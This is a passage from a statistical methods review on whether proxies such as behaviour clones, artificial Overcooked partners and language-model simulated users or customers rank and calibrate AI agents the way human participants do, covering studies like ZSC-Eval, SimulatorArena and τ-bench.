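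A study should measure how well pairs of people score together. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that GOAT and its rivals tied in Counter Circuit because they were all close to the best possible score. If pairs of experienced people scored much higher in the same kitchen, that explanation would be wrong. Human pairs also provide a baseline for judging other scores. For example, an average of 80 points is impressive if two people usually reach 70, but disappointing if they usually reach 150.

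The TALENTS researchers removed games by inactive participants and questionnaires from people who failed attention checks. Both rules are sensible, but they excluded a large share of the data. With three agents and three groups of participants, the statistical test has 2 × (number of people − 3) error degrees of freedom. The reported values, 166 for scores and 122 for ratings, imply that about 86 of the 119 participants remained in the score analysis and about 64 in the ratings analysis.

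Such losses matter if they are related to the agents. A participant may stop playing because the agent keeps blocking the way, and a rule that drops inactive players then deletes evidence against that agent. COLE's developers discarded 18 of 148 questionnaires for problems such as missing answers or zeros for every question. A participant who gave all zeros may have just clicked through the form, or may have disliked both agents. If researchers write down their exclusion rules, main outcome and statistical test before they see any data, readers at least know that the researchers didn't choose these to suit the results.

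With those exclusions, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and an agent trained as a best response to a whole population of partners (p = .003 for the overall difference between agents). Its ratings for fluency and trust were significantly higher than those of the best-response agent, but not those of GAMMA. The score result is an average over three kitchens, which can hide a kitchen where TALENTS did worse, especially when the scores in one kitchen are ten times as large as in another. With simulated partners, TALENTS had scored far higher than the best-response agent in the open kitchen (842 against 470) but lower in Forced Coordination (57 against 79).

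### How many people are enough?

Suppose each participant plays once with agent A and once with agent B, and the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of SD across participants, the average difference over n participants has a standard error of SD/√n.

By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the agents are equally good. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting the difference sought equal to 2.8 × SD/√n and solving for n gives

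n = 7.84 × (SD of the paired difference)² / (difference sought)².

If the SD is 40 points, detecting a difference of one soup (20 points) takes about 32 people (7.84 × 1,600/400 = 31.4). Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 126 (7.84 × 1,600/100 = 125.4). Halving the difference quadruples the number of participants needed, so a few dozen people are enough to identify a clearly better agent but too few to rank two good ones.

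The formula also shows that a study needs fewer people if each person plays with both agents. Suppose individual scores have an SD of 40, and a person's scores with the two agents have a correlation of 0.5. The SD of the paired difference is then also 40, so a study with 32 people can detect a one-soup difference. If separate groups played with each agent, the study would need 63 people per group, or 126 in all.

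The SD usually comes from a pilot study, which is often too small to estimate it well. With five people, the 95% confidence interval for the SD runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, assuming the differences follow a bell curve. Since the number of people needed depends on the square of the SD, the study might need eight times as many as planned.

Comparing many agents further raises the number of people needed. Chaudhary and colleagues made ten comparisons, five in each kitchen, and lowered their threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005 so that luck would be less likely to produce a false winner. That threshold changes the 7.84 in the formula to about 13.3, so detecting the one-soup difference takes 54 people instead of 32.

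Their paper calls GOAT "statistically equivalent" to MEP and GAMMA in Counter Circuit, but the test can't establish that. A study that is too small will find no significant difference between a good agent and a slightly better one. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter, say 10 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10.

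The significant results have a different problem. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for GOAT against one rival in Multi-Strategy Counter. With scores from 40 independent people, that would require an average difference more than a thousand times its standard error, which is not believable for people playing Overcooked. The test may have treated many measurements from the same person as if they came from different people. GOAT's 38% lead in that kitchen is large, so it may well be better there, but we can't use these p-values to judge how certain that is.

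### Why the score is not enough

A capable person can hide an agent's faults by doing its work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to detect this. The method finds pairs of actions in which one player creates the condition the other needs, such as one cook putting an onion on the counter and the other picking it up. The exchange is constructive if the onion ends up in a soup the team serves and the players haven't just passed it back and forth.

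They recruited 36 students, 31 of whom took part in the final study, and tested agents from four methods: COLE, MEP, and two others called HSP and FCP. These are the averages with human partners:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive exchanges | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 44.10 | 8.69 |
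| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

In Forced Coordination, score and constructive exchanges are strongly correlated (0.81), mostly because every soup requires the same four exchanges. One cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so the team must pass three onions and a dish for each soup. Dividing each score by 20 and multiplying by four gives almost exactly the number of exchanges in the table. In that kitchen, the new measure therefore adds hardly any information beyond the score.

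In Counter Circuit, where one cook can make soup alone, the correlation falls to 0.19. The COLE agent's teams served nearly four soups there with fewer than two constructive exchanges. People put down items that the agents could have used, and the agents missed between 70% and 98% of these opportunities. Some of these items may not have been meant for the agents, since a player can put down an onion just to free their hands.

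Biswas and colleagues strengthened this result with a second experiment, in which they paired the agents in Counter Circuit with a scripted cook that kept placing onions on the counter for its partner. COLE and MEP averaged 36 and 43 points, while HSP and FCP scored zero. With people, HSP and FCP had averaged 41 and 23, presumably because people noticed that passing onions didn't work and did more of the cooking themselves. If researchers scored the agents only on games with people, they would credit the agents for that adjustment.

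Two cooks who work well side by side may have little reason to pass anything, so a low number of exchanges isn't bad in itself. The problem with these agents is that they couldn't cooperate when their partner tried to. Researchers can only see this if they record what each player did as well as the final score.

Records of play still don't show how the person experienced the partnership. Participants in the GOAT study also rated how frustrating each agent was. GOAT's ratings were comparable with its rivals', even though it scored much higher than they did in one of the kitchens. A company that wants people to keep using its agent would need to know how frustrating they find it.

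Questionnaires need validating too, and Attig and colleagues designed their study to do this. Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as that it made its goals clear, which people rate from 1 to 6. A second questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale, has nine statements about the sense of being a team and about what the person and the partner each contributed.

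In the Hanabi study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with Piers, an agent whose rules derive from human play, and two with Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The average cooperativity ratings were 4.1 for the human partner, 3.7 for Piers and 2.4 for Rainbow. The researchers had predicted this order. The scale therefore detects large differences between partners, and Rainbow's low rating is what one would expect of an agent that learned with a single fixed partner.

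The smaller gap between Piers and the human partner is less certain. After the games but before the questionnaire, participants learned whether their partner was a person or a machine. This could not have affected how they played, but it could have affected their ratings. A few tenths of a point in favour of a human partner might reflect what people think of machines in general.

It is also unclear how much the cooperativity scale adds beyond simpler questions. Across the Hanabi and chatbot studies, its correlation with ratings of the partner's competence averaged 0.74, and for human partners it was 0.84. People who rate a partner as competent mostly rate it as cooperative too. The scale is most useful when competence and cooperativity differ, as with a skilled agent that ignores its partner.

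### Would another group of people give the same answer?

The cooperativity scale has excellent internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.90 in every sample. Alpha measures how much the answers to different questions agree. It doesn't measure whether another 94 students would give Piers the same average rating. That depends on the reliability of the human average, which is how closely it would repeat if the researchers ran the study again with new people from the same population.

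To compare a proxy with people, we need to know how much people's scores vary. Suppose 32 people each play once with an agent, and their scores have an SD of 40 points. Their average has a standard error of 40/√32, or about 7 points. If another 32 people play with the same agent, the two groups' averages will typically differ by about 10 points by chance. So a proxy that scores 10 points away from the first group's average is no further off than a second group of people would typically be.

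When a study tests several agents, reliability can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1:

reliability = (variance of the agents' true scores) / (variance of the true scores + squared standard error).

The four imaginary agents from the first section had true scores of 120, 100, 80 and 60 with people, which have a variance of 500. If a separate group of 32 people tests each agent, the squared standard error is 1,600/32 = 50, and the reliability is 500/550, or 0.91. If the agents were only 5 points apart, the variance of their true scores would be 31.25 and the reliability would fall to 0.38, even though the test was the same. A study that reliably tells good agents from bad ones can therefore be unreliable for comparing the best few.

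Reliability also limits how well any proxy can appear to do. Even a proxy that reproduced every agent's true score would have an expected correlation of only about √reliability with the measured human averages, which is 0.95 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.6 in the second case might reject the proxy because of noise in the human scores.

The true scores are unknown in a real study, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated batches. They recruit a second group in the same way, test the same agents, and correlate the two sets of averages. If the batches differ only by chance, that correlation estimates the reliability. Splitting one batch in half at random is cheaper, but each half has fewer people, and both halves come from the same week, website and advertisement. A separately recruited batch also shows how much the averages change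 with those circumstances.

Researchers should compare the two batches' score levels as well as the correlation between them. If the second batch happens to include more experienced players, every agent might score 15 points higher while the order stays the same. The human ranking would then be reliable enough to test whether a proxy ranks the agents the same way. The proxy's calibration would be much harder to judge, because a proxy that matched the first batch exactly would be 15 points too low for the second.

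## Do proxies rank agents in the same order as people do?

To check a proxy's ranking, researchers have several agents play with both the proxy and people, then compare the two rankings. The result depends heavily on how many agents they test and how different those agents are.

### Measuring agreement between two orders

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, r_s, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman. Each agent gets one rank for its score with people and another for its score with the proxy. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents,

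r_s = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

The rank correlation r_s is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Proxy X, one of the two imaginary proxies in the first section, has a rank correlation of 1 with people. Proxy Y reverses people's order of the four agents, so the differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and r_s = 1 − 120/60 = −1.

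The formula ignores the gaps between scores. If a proxy swaps two agents with adjacent ranks, r_s falls by the same amount whether people scored 1 point or 50 points more with one agent than the other.

### Artificial partners instead of clones

The most direct comparison in Overcooked comes from Wang and colleagues. Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, replaces clones with artificial partners that need no human recordings.

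Each partner gets its habits from a modified reward function:

partner's reward = game reward + Σ (weight of event × whether the event just happened).

The events include picking up a dish, putting an onion in a pot and delivering a soup. A partner with a weight of −20 on deliveries, for instance, has a reason to cook and leave the serving to someone else. At most three events can have nonzero weights, which rules out very strange behaviour. The game reward stays in the sum so that partners don't sabotage the team.

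Each partner trains alongside a second agent that receives only the ordinary game reward and becomes an approximate best response to the partner. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 partners this way and discarded any that couldn't deliver a single soup when paired with its best response.

Many of the remaining partners need much the same help. For example, a cook that never picks up dishes and a cook that never serves both need someone else to carry the soup. The researchers therefore chose partners whose best responses differ, even if other partners looked more varied themselves. They describe each best response i by a list, θᵢ, that counts how often it does each thing in a game. They build a table K in which the entry for i and j is θᵢ · θⱼ (the sum of the products of matching counts). The determinant of K measures how varied the best responses are.

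A simple example counts only onions and soups. If one best response handles four onions and no soups, and another handles four soups and no onions, the determinant is 16 × 16 − 0 × 0 = 256. If the second handles four onions and one soup, the determinant drops to 16 × 17 − 16 × 16 = 16, because the two are nearly alike. The researchers sampled many subsets of partners and kept the one with the highest determinant. They then added earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners. Most kitchens ended up with 20 partners.

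Some partners cook much better than others, so ZSC-Eval divides the agent's score with each partner by the score that the partner's best response achieves. For example, an agent that gets 45 points with a clumsy partner that can reach at most 60 has a ratio of 0.75, but if it gets 100 with a skilled partner that can reach 200, the ratio is only 0.5. The final score is the average of the middle half of the ratios, so a few extreme partners have little effect on it.

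### Three sets of partners against 145 people

Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university and kept data from 145. Each person played a one-minute game with each of seven agents in Coordination Ring and again in Counter Circuit. The comparison with other partners covers five of the seven: the MEP and COLE agents, a plain self-play agent, and agents trained with FCP and HSP. FCP trains an agent with partners from several self-play runs, including weaker versions saved partway through training. HSP trains an agent partly with partners that have modified reward functions, much like those in ZSC-Eval.

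These are the ranks in the version published at NeurIPS in 2024:

| Kitchen | Partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | r_s with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Clone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
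| | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| | Clone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations and concluded that ZSC-Eval comes closest to evaluation with people. In Coordination Ring, however, the clone and ZSC-Eval's partners produce the same order, so the evidence for preferring ZSC-Eval to a clone comes from Counter Circuit, where the two orders differ only in the positions of HSP and MEP, which are swapped. HSP may have an advantage with partners that resemble its training partners, but people also put it first in Counter Circuit.

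The self-play agents are the poorest guide in both kitchens. In Counter Circuit they put COLE first, while people put it fourth.

### What five agents can prove

Wang and colleagues report the ranks and correlations. The probabilities and pair counts that follow are new calculations from their ranks.

Five agents can be ranked in 120 different orders, all equally likely if a proxy's order is unrelated to the human one. One of them matches the human order exactly, and four differ from it by a swap of two neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.90. An unrelated proxy would therefore reach 0.90 or more with probability 5/120, or about 4%, and 0.60 or more with probability 21/120, or 17.5%. So the clone's 0.60 in Counter Circuit is weak evidence that its order is related to the human order.

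Even the 4% figure overstates the evidence, because plain self-play was already known to do badly with unfamiliar partners. Someone who ranked self-play last and guessed the order of the other four agents would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.90 in 4 of the 24 possible orderings (17%), and at least 0.60 in 11 of them (46%).

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranks fourth and self-play fifth whether the agents are paired with people, the clone or ZSC-Eval's partners. The top three with people are HSP, FCP and MEP, in that order, and the clone reverses them. The clone's ranking matches the human one on seven of the ten possible pairs, but all seven include COLE or self-play. A team that used the clone to choose among the top three would have picked MEP, which scored lowest of the three with people.

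That doesn't prove that clones are bad at comparing good agents. A random order of three agents has a one in six chance of being exactly reversed, and the same chance of being exactly right, as ZSC-Eval's was. The three agents may also have had similar scores with people, which a table of ranks doesn't show. The remedy is to test more agents, because chance then has less effect on r_s. If the two orders are unrelated, r_s has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n agents, which is 0.5 with five agents, 0.23 with 20 and 0.14 with 50.

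Pooling results from several papers is a risky way to get more agents, because two agents with the same method name can be very different. COLE's developers found that their agent scored higher with a clone in Coordination Ring than MEP's did. Wang and colleagues, who trained their own version of COLE with a simpler rule for choosing practice partners, found the opposite. Comparing a proxy's ranking with people's is only meaningful if both play with the same trained agents.

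### Noise makes a good proxy look worse

Noise in the human averages limits the correlation that even a perfect proxy can reach, as the previous section explained, and noise in the proxy's own averages lowers it further. The noise makes each set of scores more variable, but if the two sets of errors are independent, it adds nothing to what the scores have in common. The correlation therefore shrinks, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

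observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × proxy reliability).

The formula applies to Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and measures how close they lie to a straight line. The formula is an approximation for rank correlations.

If the human averages have a reliability of 0.6 and the proxy's have 0.95, a perfect proxy would show a correlation of √0.57, or about 0.75. The human averages usually set this limit, because a proxy can play thousands more games. Extra games remove random noise but not systematic errors, such as a clone always blocking the same doorway, and those errors lower the true correlation.

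Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With these reliabilities, an observed 0.60 becomes 0.79, but an observed 0.80 becomes 1.06, which is impossible for a correlation. This happens because a correlation based on a few agents is very uncertain, and the correction does not reduce that uncertainty. It is safer to publish the uncorrected figure and the two reliabilities alongside the corrected one.

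### Easy comparisons and hard ones

The same proxy can get a high or a low correlation depending on which agents are in the test, even if it is equally accurate for all of them. Suppose a proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. For the four imaginary agents, whose human scores have a variance of 500, its expected correlation is about √(500/600), or 0.91. If neighboring agents were only 5 points apart, it would be about √(31.25/131.25), or 0.49.

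Weak agents can therefore raise a correlation. In Counter Circuit, the clone reverses the order of the top three agents, which gives an r_s of −1. Adding agents so poor that everyone ranks them correctly at the bottom would raise r_s to 0.60 with five agents in total, 0.86 with seven, and 0.95 with ten. The last figure would be highly significant in a statistical test, although the proxy would still pick the wrong agent out of the best three.

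Agreement on closely matched agents is a harder test and a more relevant one, because developers usually want to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, or whether a new method improves on the best existing one. In the GOAT study, for example, the clone's scores separated GOAT from MEP and GAMMA in Counter Circuit, but people's scores did not.

A more informative report would group pairs of agents by the gap between their human scores and give the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly at each gap size. The human study has to be large enough to order the close pairs reliably.

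The choice of kitchen also matters, because some kitchens show little difference between methods. Wang and colleagues found this in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even plain self-play does well.

### Two Overcooked studies from 2026

Two newer papers tested the same methods with clones and with people. Each did so mainly to show that the training method it introduces works, not to evaluate clones as proxies.

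*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents CECP, a method that trains an agent with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens. The paper compares CECP with five other methods in a study of 73 people. Each person was assigned one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one game with each method's agent. The held-out proxy was a clone built from only five recordings per kitchen.

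CECP ranked first of six methods both with the clone and with people. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clone's average covers five kitchens and the human average covers only two. A random ranking would also put the same method first one time in six.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence. Its method, SBC, penalises practice partners for coming close to certain situations, so they must find other ways of doing the job. The agent then learns to work with all of these partners. In the human study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one with an agent from each of seven methods in each of five kitchens. SBC came first in all five kitchens, both with people and with a clone.

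A random order would get the winner right in one kitchen out of seven, so getting it right in all five is very unlikely to be luck. But this was an easy comparison. In Coordination Ring, SBC agents from separate training runs averaged 316 points together, while the next best method averaged 175. Even a proxy much too crude for close comparisons can reveal a lead that large.

Publication also favours agreement about the winner, because a new method that won with a clone but lost with people would be harder to publish. In papers that introduce a new method, agreement that it won is therefore weaker evidence than agreement about the order of the methods it beat, which the researchers had less reason to care about.

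Both papers state who won and show the other scores with clones and people in charts. Kang and colleagues do give some figures that hint at how the rest of the order might compare. They list cross-play scores for each kitchen and, for six of the methods, the average number of deliveries per game with people. The middle column here averages the cross-play scores over the five kitchens:

| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
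|---|---|---|
| SBC | 278.6 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 223.8 | 1.4 |
| Plain self-play | 153.8 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153.4 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126.4 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 107.6 | 2.1 |

SBC is first in both columns, but the other agents rank quite differently. E3T, which trains an agent with a partner that sometimes acts at random, is fifth in cross-play and second in deliveries with people. The rank correlation between the columns, calculated for this report, is only 0.03. It rises to 0.46 if the cross-play average leaves out Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where scores are far higher than elsewhere. Because leaving out one kitchen changes the correlation so much, it can't support a firm conclusion.

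The delivery counts seem to cover only the agent's actions, because for two of the methods the number of items received is greater than the number passed. If so, a low count might mean that the person did the serving. Cross-play is also a different test from playing with a clone, so the table can't show how well scores with the clone ranked the other methods. It does show that two tests can put the same method clearly first and rank nearly all the others differently.

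### Ratings from simulated users

The same problems appear with language-model users. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants. People asked for help with either a maths problem or a document they were writing, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in similar conversations and, in a separate step, rate the assistants. The proxy is therefore a simulated user combined with a simulated judge.

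The plain version of the simulated user is given the task and reasons before writing each message. It tends to be wordier and more polite than real people. Other versions also get a profile that GPT-4o writes from a real person's conversation. The profile that worked best for maths describes how the person interacts, such as the length of their messages and how often they ask for clarification. The best one for documents also covers the person's writing style and what they wanted from the document.

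To compare ratings, Dou and colleagues split each assistant's conversations into three groups, by the difficulty of the maths problem or by the type of document. This gives 27 groups, and the main results in the paper are correlations across them. They also report correlations across the nine assistants:

| Spearman correlation with people's ratings | Maths, 27 groups | Maths, 9 assistants | Documents, 27 groups | Documents, 9 assistants |
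|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulated user | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| With the best profile | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Across the nine maths tutors, the simulated user without a profile does slightly better than the one with a profile. The difference is too small to mean much with nine tutors, but it doesn't support the idea that profiles improve the ranking. The correlations across 27 groups suggest that profiles make a simulated user clearly better, but those groups are not individual assistants. A simulated user can raise that correlation by reflecting the fact that people give lower ratings on harder problems, which doesn't help in choosing an assistant.

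The profiles may also give a proxy information it shouldn't have. They come from the same conversations that people rated, and they include how a person expressed emotions such as frustration. If a bad assistant annoyed someone, the profile could describe an annoyed user, and the simulated conversation with that assistant might go badly for that reason.

For documents, the low correlations across nine assistants are weak evidence against the simulated users, because people rated seven of the nine almost equally, between 8.45 and 8.82. When two people used the same assistant for the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time, which suggests that individual ratings have a standard deviation of around 1 point. An average of 51 ratings then has a standard error of 1/√51, or 0.14. The seven averages have a standard deviation of 0.13, about what chance would produce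 if the seven assistants were equally good, so even a perfect proxy could not have matched their order reliably.

The other two assistants, both versions of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, averaged 5.92 and 7.45. Their low scores explain why Pearson's correlation for the same nine assistants is 0.93 with the best profile, while Spearman's is 0.37. Pearson's correlation depends heavily on the two assistants far below the rest, whereas Spearman's depends much more on the order of the other seven, most of which is probably noise. The proxy has therefore been shown only to spot two bad writing assistants, although the 0.93 alone would suggest that it ranks all nine almost perfectly.

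Dou and colleagues also separated the effect of the simulated judge from that of the simulated user. When GPT-4o rated the real people's conversations, its ratings correlated with people's own ratings across the 27 groups at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. With simulated users, the best profiles reached 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents. For documents, replacing the person in the conversation lowered the correlation more than replacing the person's rating did.

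Resemblance to people was a poor guide to which simulated user to choose. In maths, the simulated user that was hardest to tell from a real person had a profile of the person's writing style and a limit on message length. A GPT-4o judge's accuracy at picking out the real person was within about 5 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, but this simulated user's correlation across the 27 groups was 0.63. The version that reached 0.77 was easier to tell from a real person, with the judge's accuracy about 15 points from 50%.

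Dou and colleagues then used their best simulated users to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5 that had no human ratings in the study. In document writing, 17 of the 18 received conversation ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, so nearly all of the ranking consists of differences between good assistants. Comparison with people's ratings had shown that the simulated users can identify a poor writing assistant, but not that they can rank good ones.

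## Do scores with a proxy match scores with people, and with which people?

The largest tests of a proxy's calibration use τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. In 2026, two research groups published studies that replaced the simulated customer with real people and compared the agent's success rates with each kind of customer.

τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a written policy to follow. Under the shop's policy, for example, a customer can return or exchange each delivered order only once. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its work in the database. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database would be correct. They ran a GPT-4 agent on each draft and rewrote the instructions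 until they found no ambiguity. This makes automatic scoring possible, but it also rules out customers who change their minds halfway through.

### Measuring the miss

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. To choose tasks, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successes, from zero to five. They took three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and gave each participant four of them, two harder and two easier.

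Both studies report the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between people and simulated customers over the levels of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of tasks or conversations at that level. These are the two levels with the largest gaps for participants in the United States:

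| Level | Simulated customers | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| Fourth hardest | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

With equal weights, the average gap is (30.8 + 21.0)/2 = 25.9 points over these two levels and 15.1 points over all six, so the average over the other four is about 10 points.

The match is much closer on overall success. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% with simulated customers, a difference of 4.8 points. Simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on others, and these errors mostly cancel in the average. They don't cancel in the calibration error because its formula uses absolute values, so the calibration error can be much larger than the difference in overall success, but never smaller.

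Part of the 15.1 probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ = 0.33) and being counted as a task with 0% success. Suppose the tasks' true success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Tasks that failed all five runs would then succeed in about 14% of new runs, and tasks that passed all five would succeed in about 86%. Even with the same simulated customers, new results would differ from the first ones by almost 9 points on average.

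The even spread would shrink the gap on the hardest tasks from 31 points to about 17, but the gap at the fourth level only from 21 to 18. It is only an illustration, but it suggests taking the fourth-level gap more seriously. That gap is based on three tasks, though, and one unusual task could account for much of it.

### Which people?

Seshadri and colleagues aimed for about 40 people in each group. In the United States they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. In the other countries they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

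| Participants | Success with the agent | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

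The sorting of tasks can't explain the difference between the two American groups, because the researchers compared both with the same simulated results. The 11-point difference in success doesn't depend on simulation, and it remained significant (p < 0.001) after they controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55 the difference was 19 points, although that figure includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

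The cause of the difference is less clear. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2% for the other group). But the two groups wrote messages of about the same length and took about the same number of turns. Because the researchers selected participants on race and dialect together, they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

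The differences between countries are weaker evidence. Forty people doing four tasks each produce about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so each success rate in the calculation has a standard error of nearly 10 points. This noise raises the calibration error, because gaps in either direction count against the simulated customer. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

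A standard simulated customer has one success rate with a given agent, so it can't match every group of customers when their rates differ. The simulated rate of 50.0% is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Instructing the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city lowered the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

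These changes may not mean much, because the researchers reran the simulation and re-sorted the tasks each time. With the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, which the researchers take as a sign that the measured difficulty depends on the prompt. But if true success rates were evenly spread, repeating the five runs with the same prompt would also move about 11 tasks.

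Replacing only the language model that plays the customer also changed success on the full set of shop tasks by up to 9 points, nearly as much as the difference between the two American groups. Each of those success rates averages three runs, so the true change could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

A second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covers far more tasks and simulated customers. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate batches of participants each completed the full set, which shows how much one group of people differs from another. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, including four fine-tuned to imitate users or to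 sound human.

They also sorted the tasks by difficulty more reliably. A task's difficulty was the agent's average success rate across all 31 simulated customers, so a few lucky runs with one customer could barely affect the task's level.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%. A team that relied on the model with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail about two customers in nine, when it actually failed more than one in three. With the four fine-tuned models, the agent succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following task instructions, which would mean the lower rates came from the models' mistakes rather than from realistic customer behavior.

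The paper calls ordinary simulated customers an "easy mode" for agents. In the transcripts, GPT-4o playing the customer was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, gave the item, the order and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns.

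Simulated customers were also slower to complain. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised for not knowing which reservation was which and asked the agent to help identify it. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for politeness, because the researchers counted words of frustration and blame throughout the conversation, not only after the agent made a mistake.

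### More human-like, but no better calibrated

If these traits cause the gap in success, the simulated customers most like people should also be the best calibrated. Zhou and colleagues measured likeness by comparing how often a simulated customer and people do something:

likeness = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 200 × 15.3/64.3, or about 48, and for its short messages, 200 × 1.0/30.0, or about 7. The communication style score is the average over eight such features. GPT-4o scores 31.5, while batches of people compared with one another score 87.4. Three more scores cover how customers give information, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react to errors.

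GPT-4o's calibration error is 0.096 (9.6 points), close to the 0.081 between batches of people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is even less human in style (26.4), but its calibration error is also 0.081. GPT-5.1 has the second-highest average over the four likeness scores, but its calibration error is 0.172, one of the six worst. Across all 31 simulated customers, the rank correlation between average likeness and calibration is only 0.13, calculated for this report from the published scores. Chance alone would often produce a value that far from zero.

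The human figure of 0.081 is a lenient standard. Each batch has one conversation per task, or about 33 at each of the five levels if the tasks divide evenly. With so few conversations, two batches with identical true success rates would differ by up to 9 points per level on average through chance. GPT-4o's error is therefore hard to distinguish from sampling noise. GPT-4o may be well calibrated for this agent, or the study may be too small to show that it isn't.

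A proxy's likeness to people might not predict its calibration. The score depends on whether the agent gets the facts it needs and makes the right change, so a postcode works just as well on its own as in a polite sentence. Errors can also cancel out. GPT-4o makes the agent's job easier by volunteering details, but it expresses uncertainty twice as often as people do, which could make the job harder.

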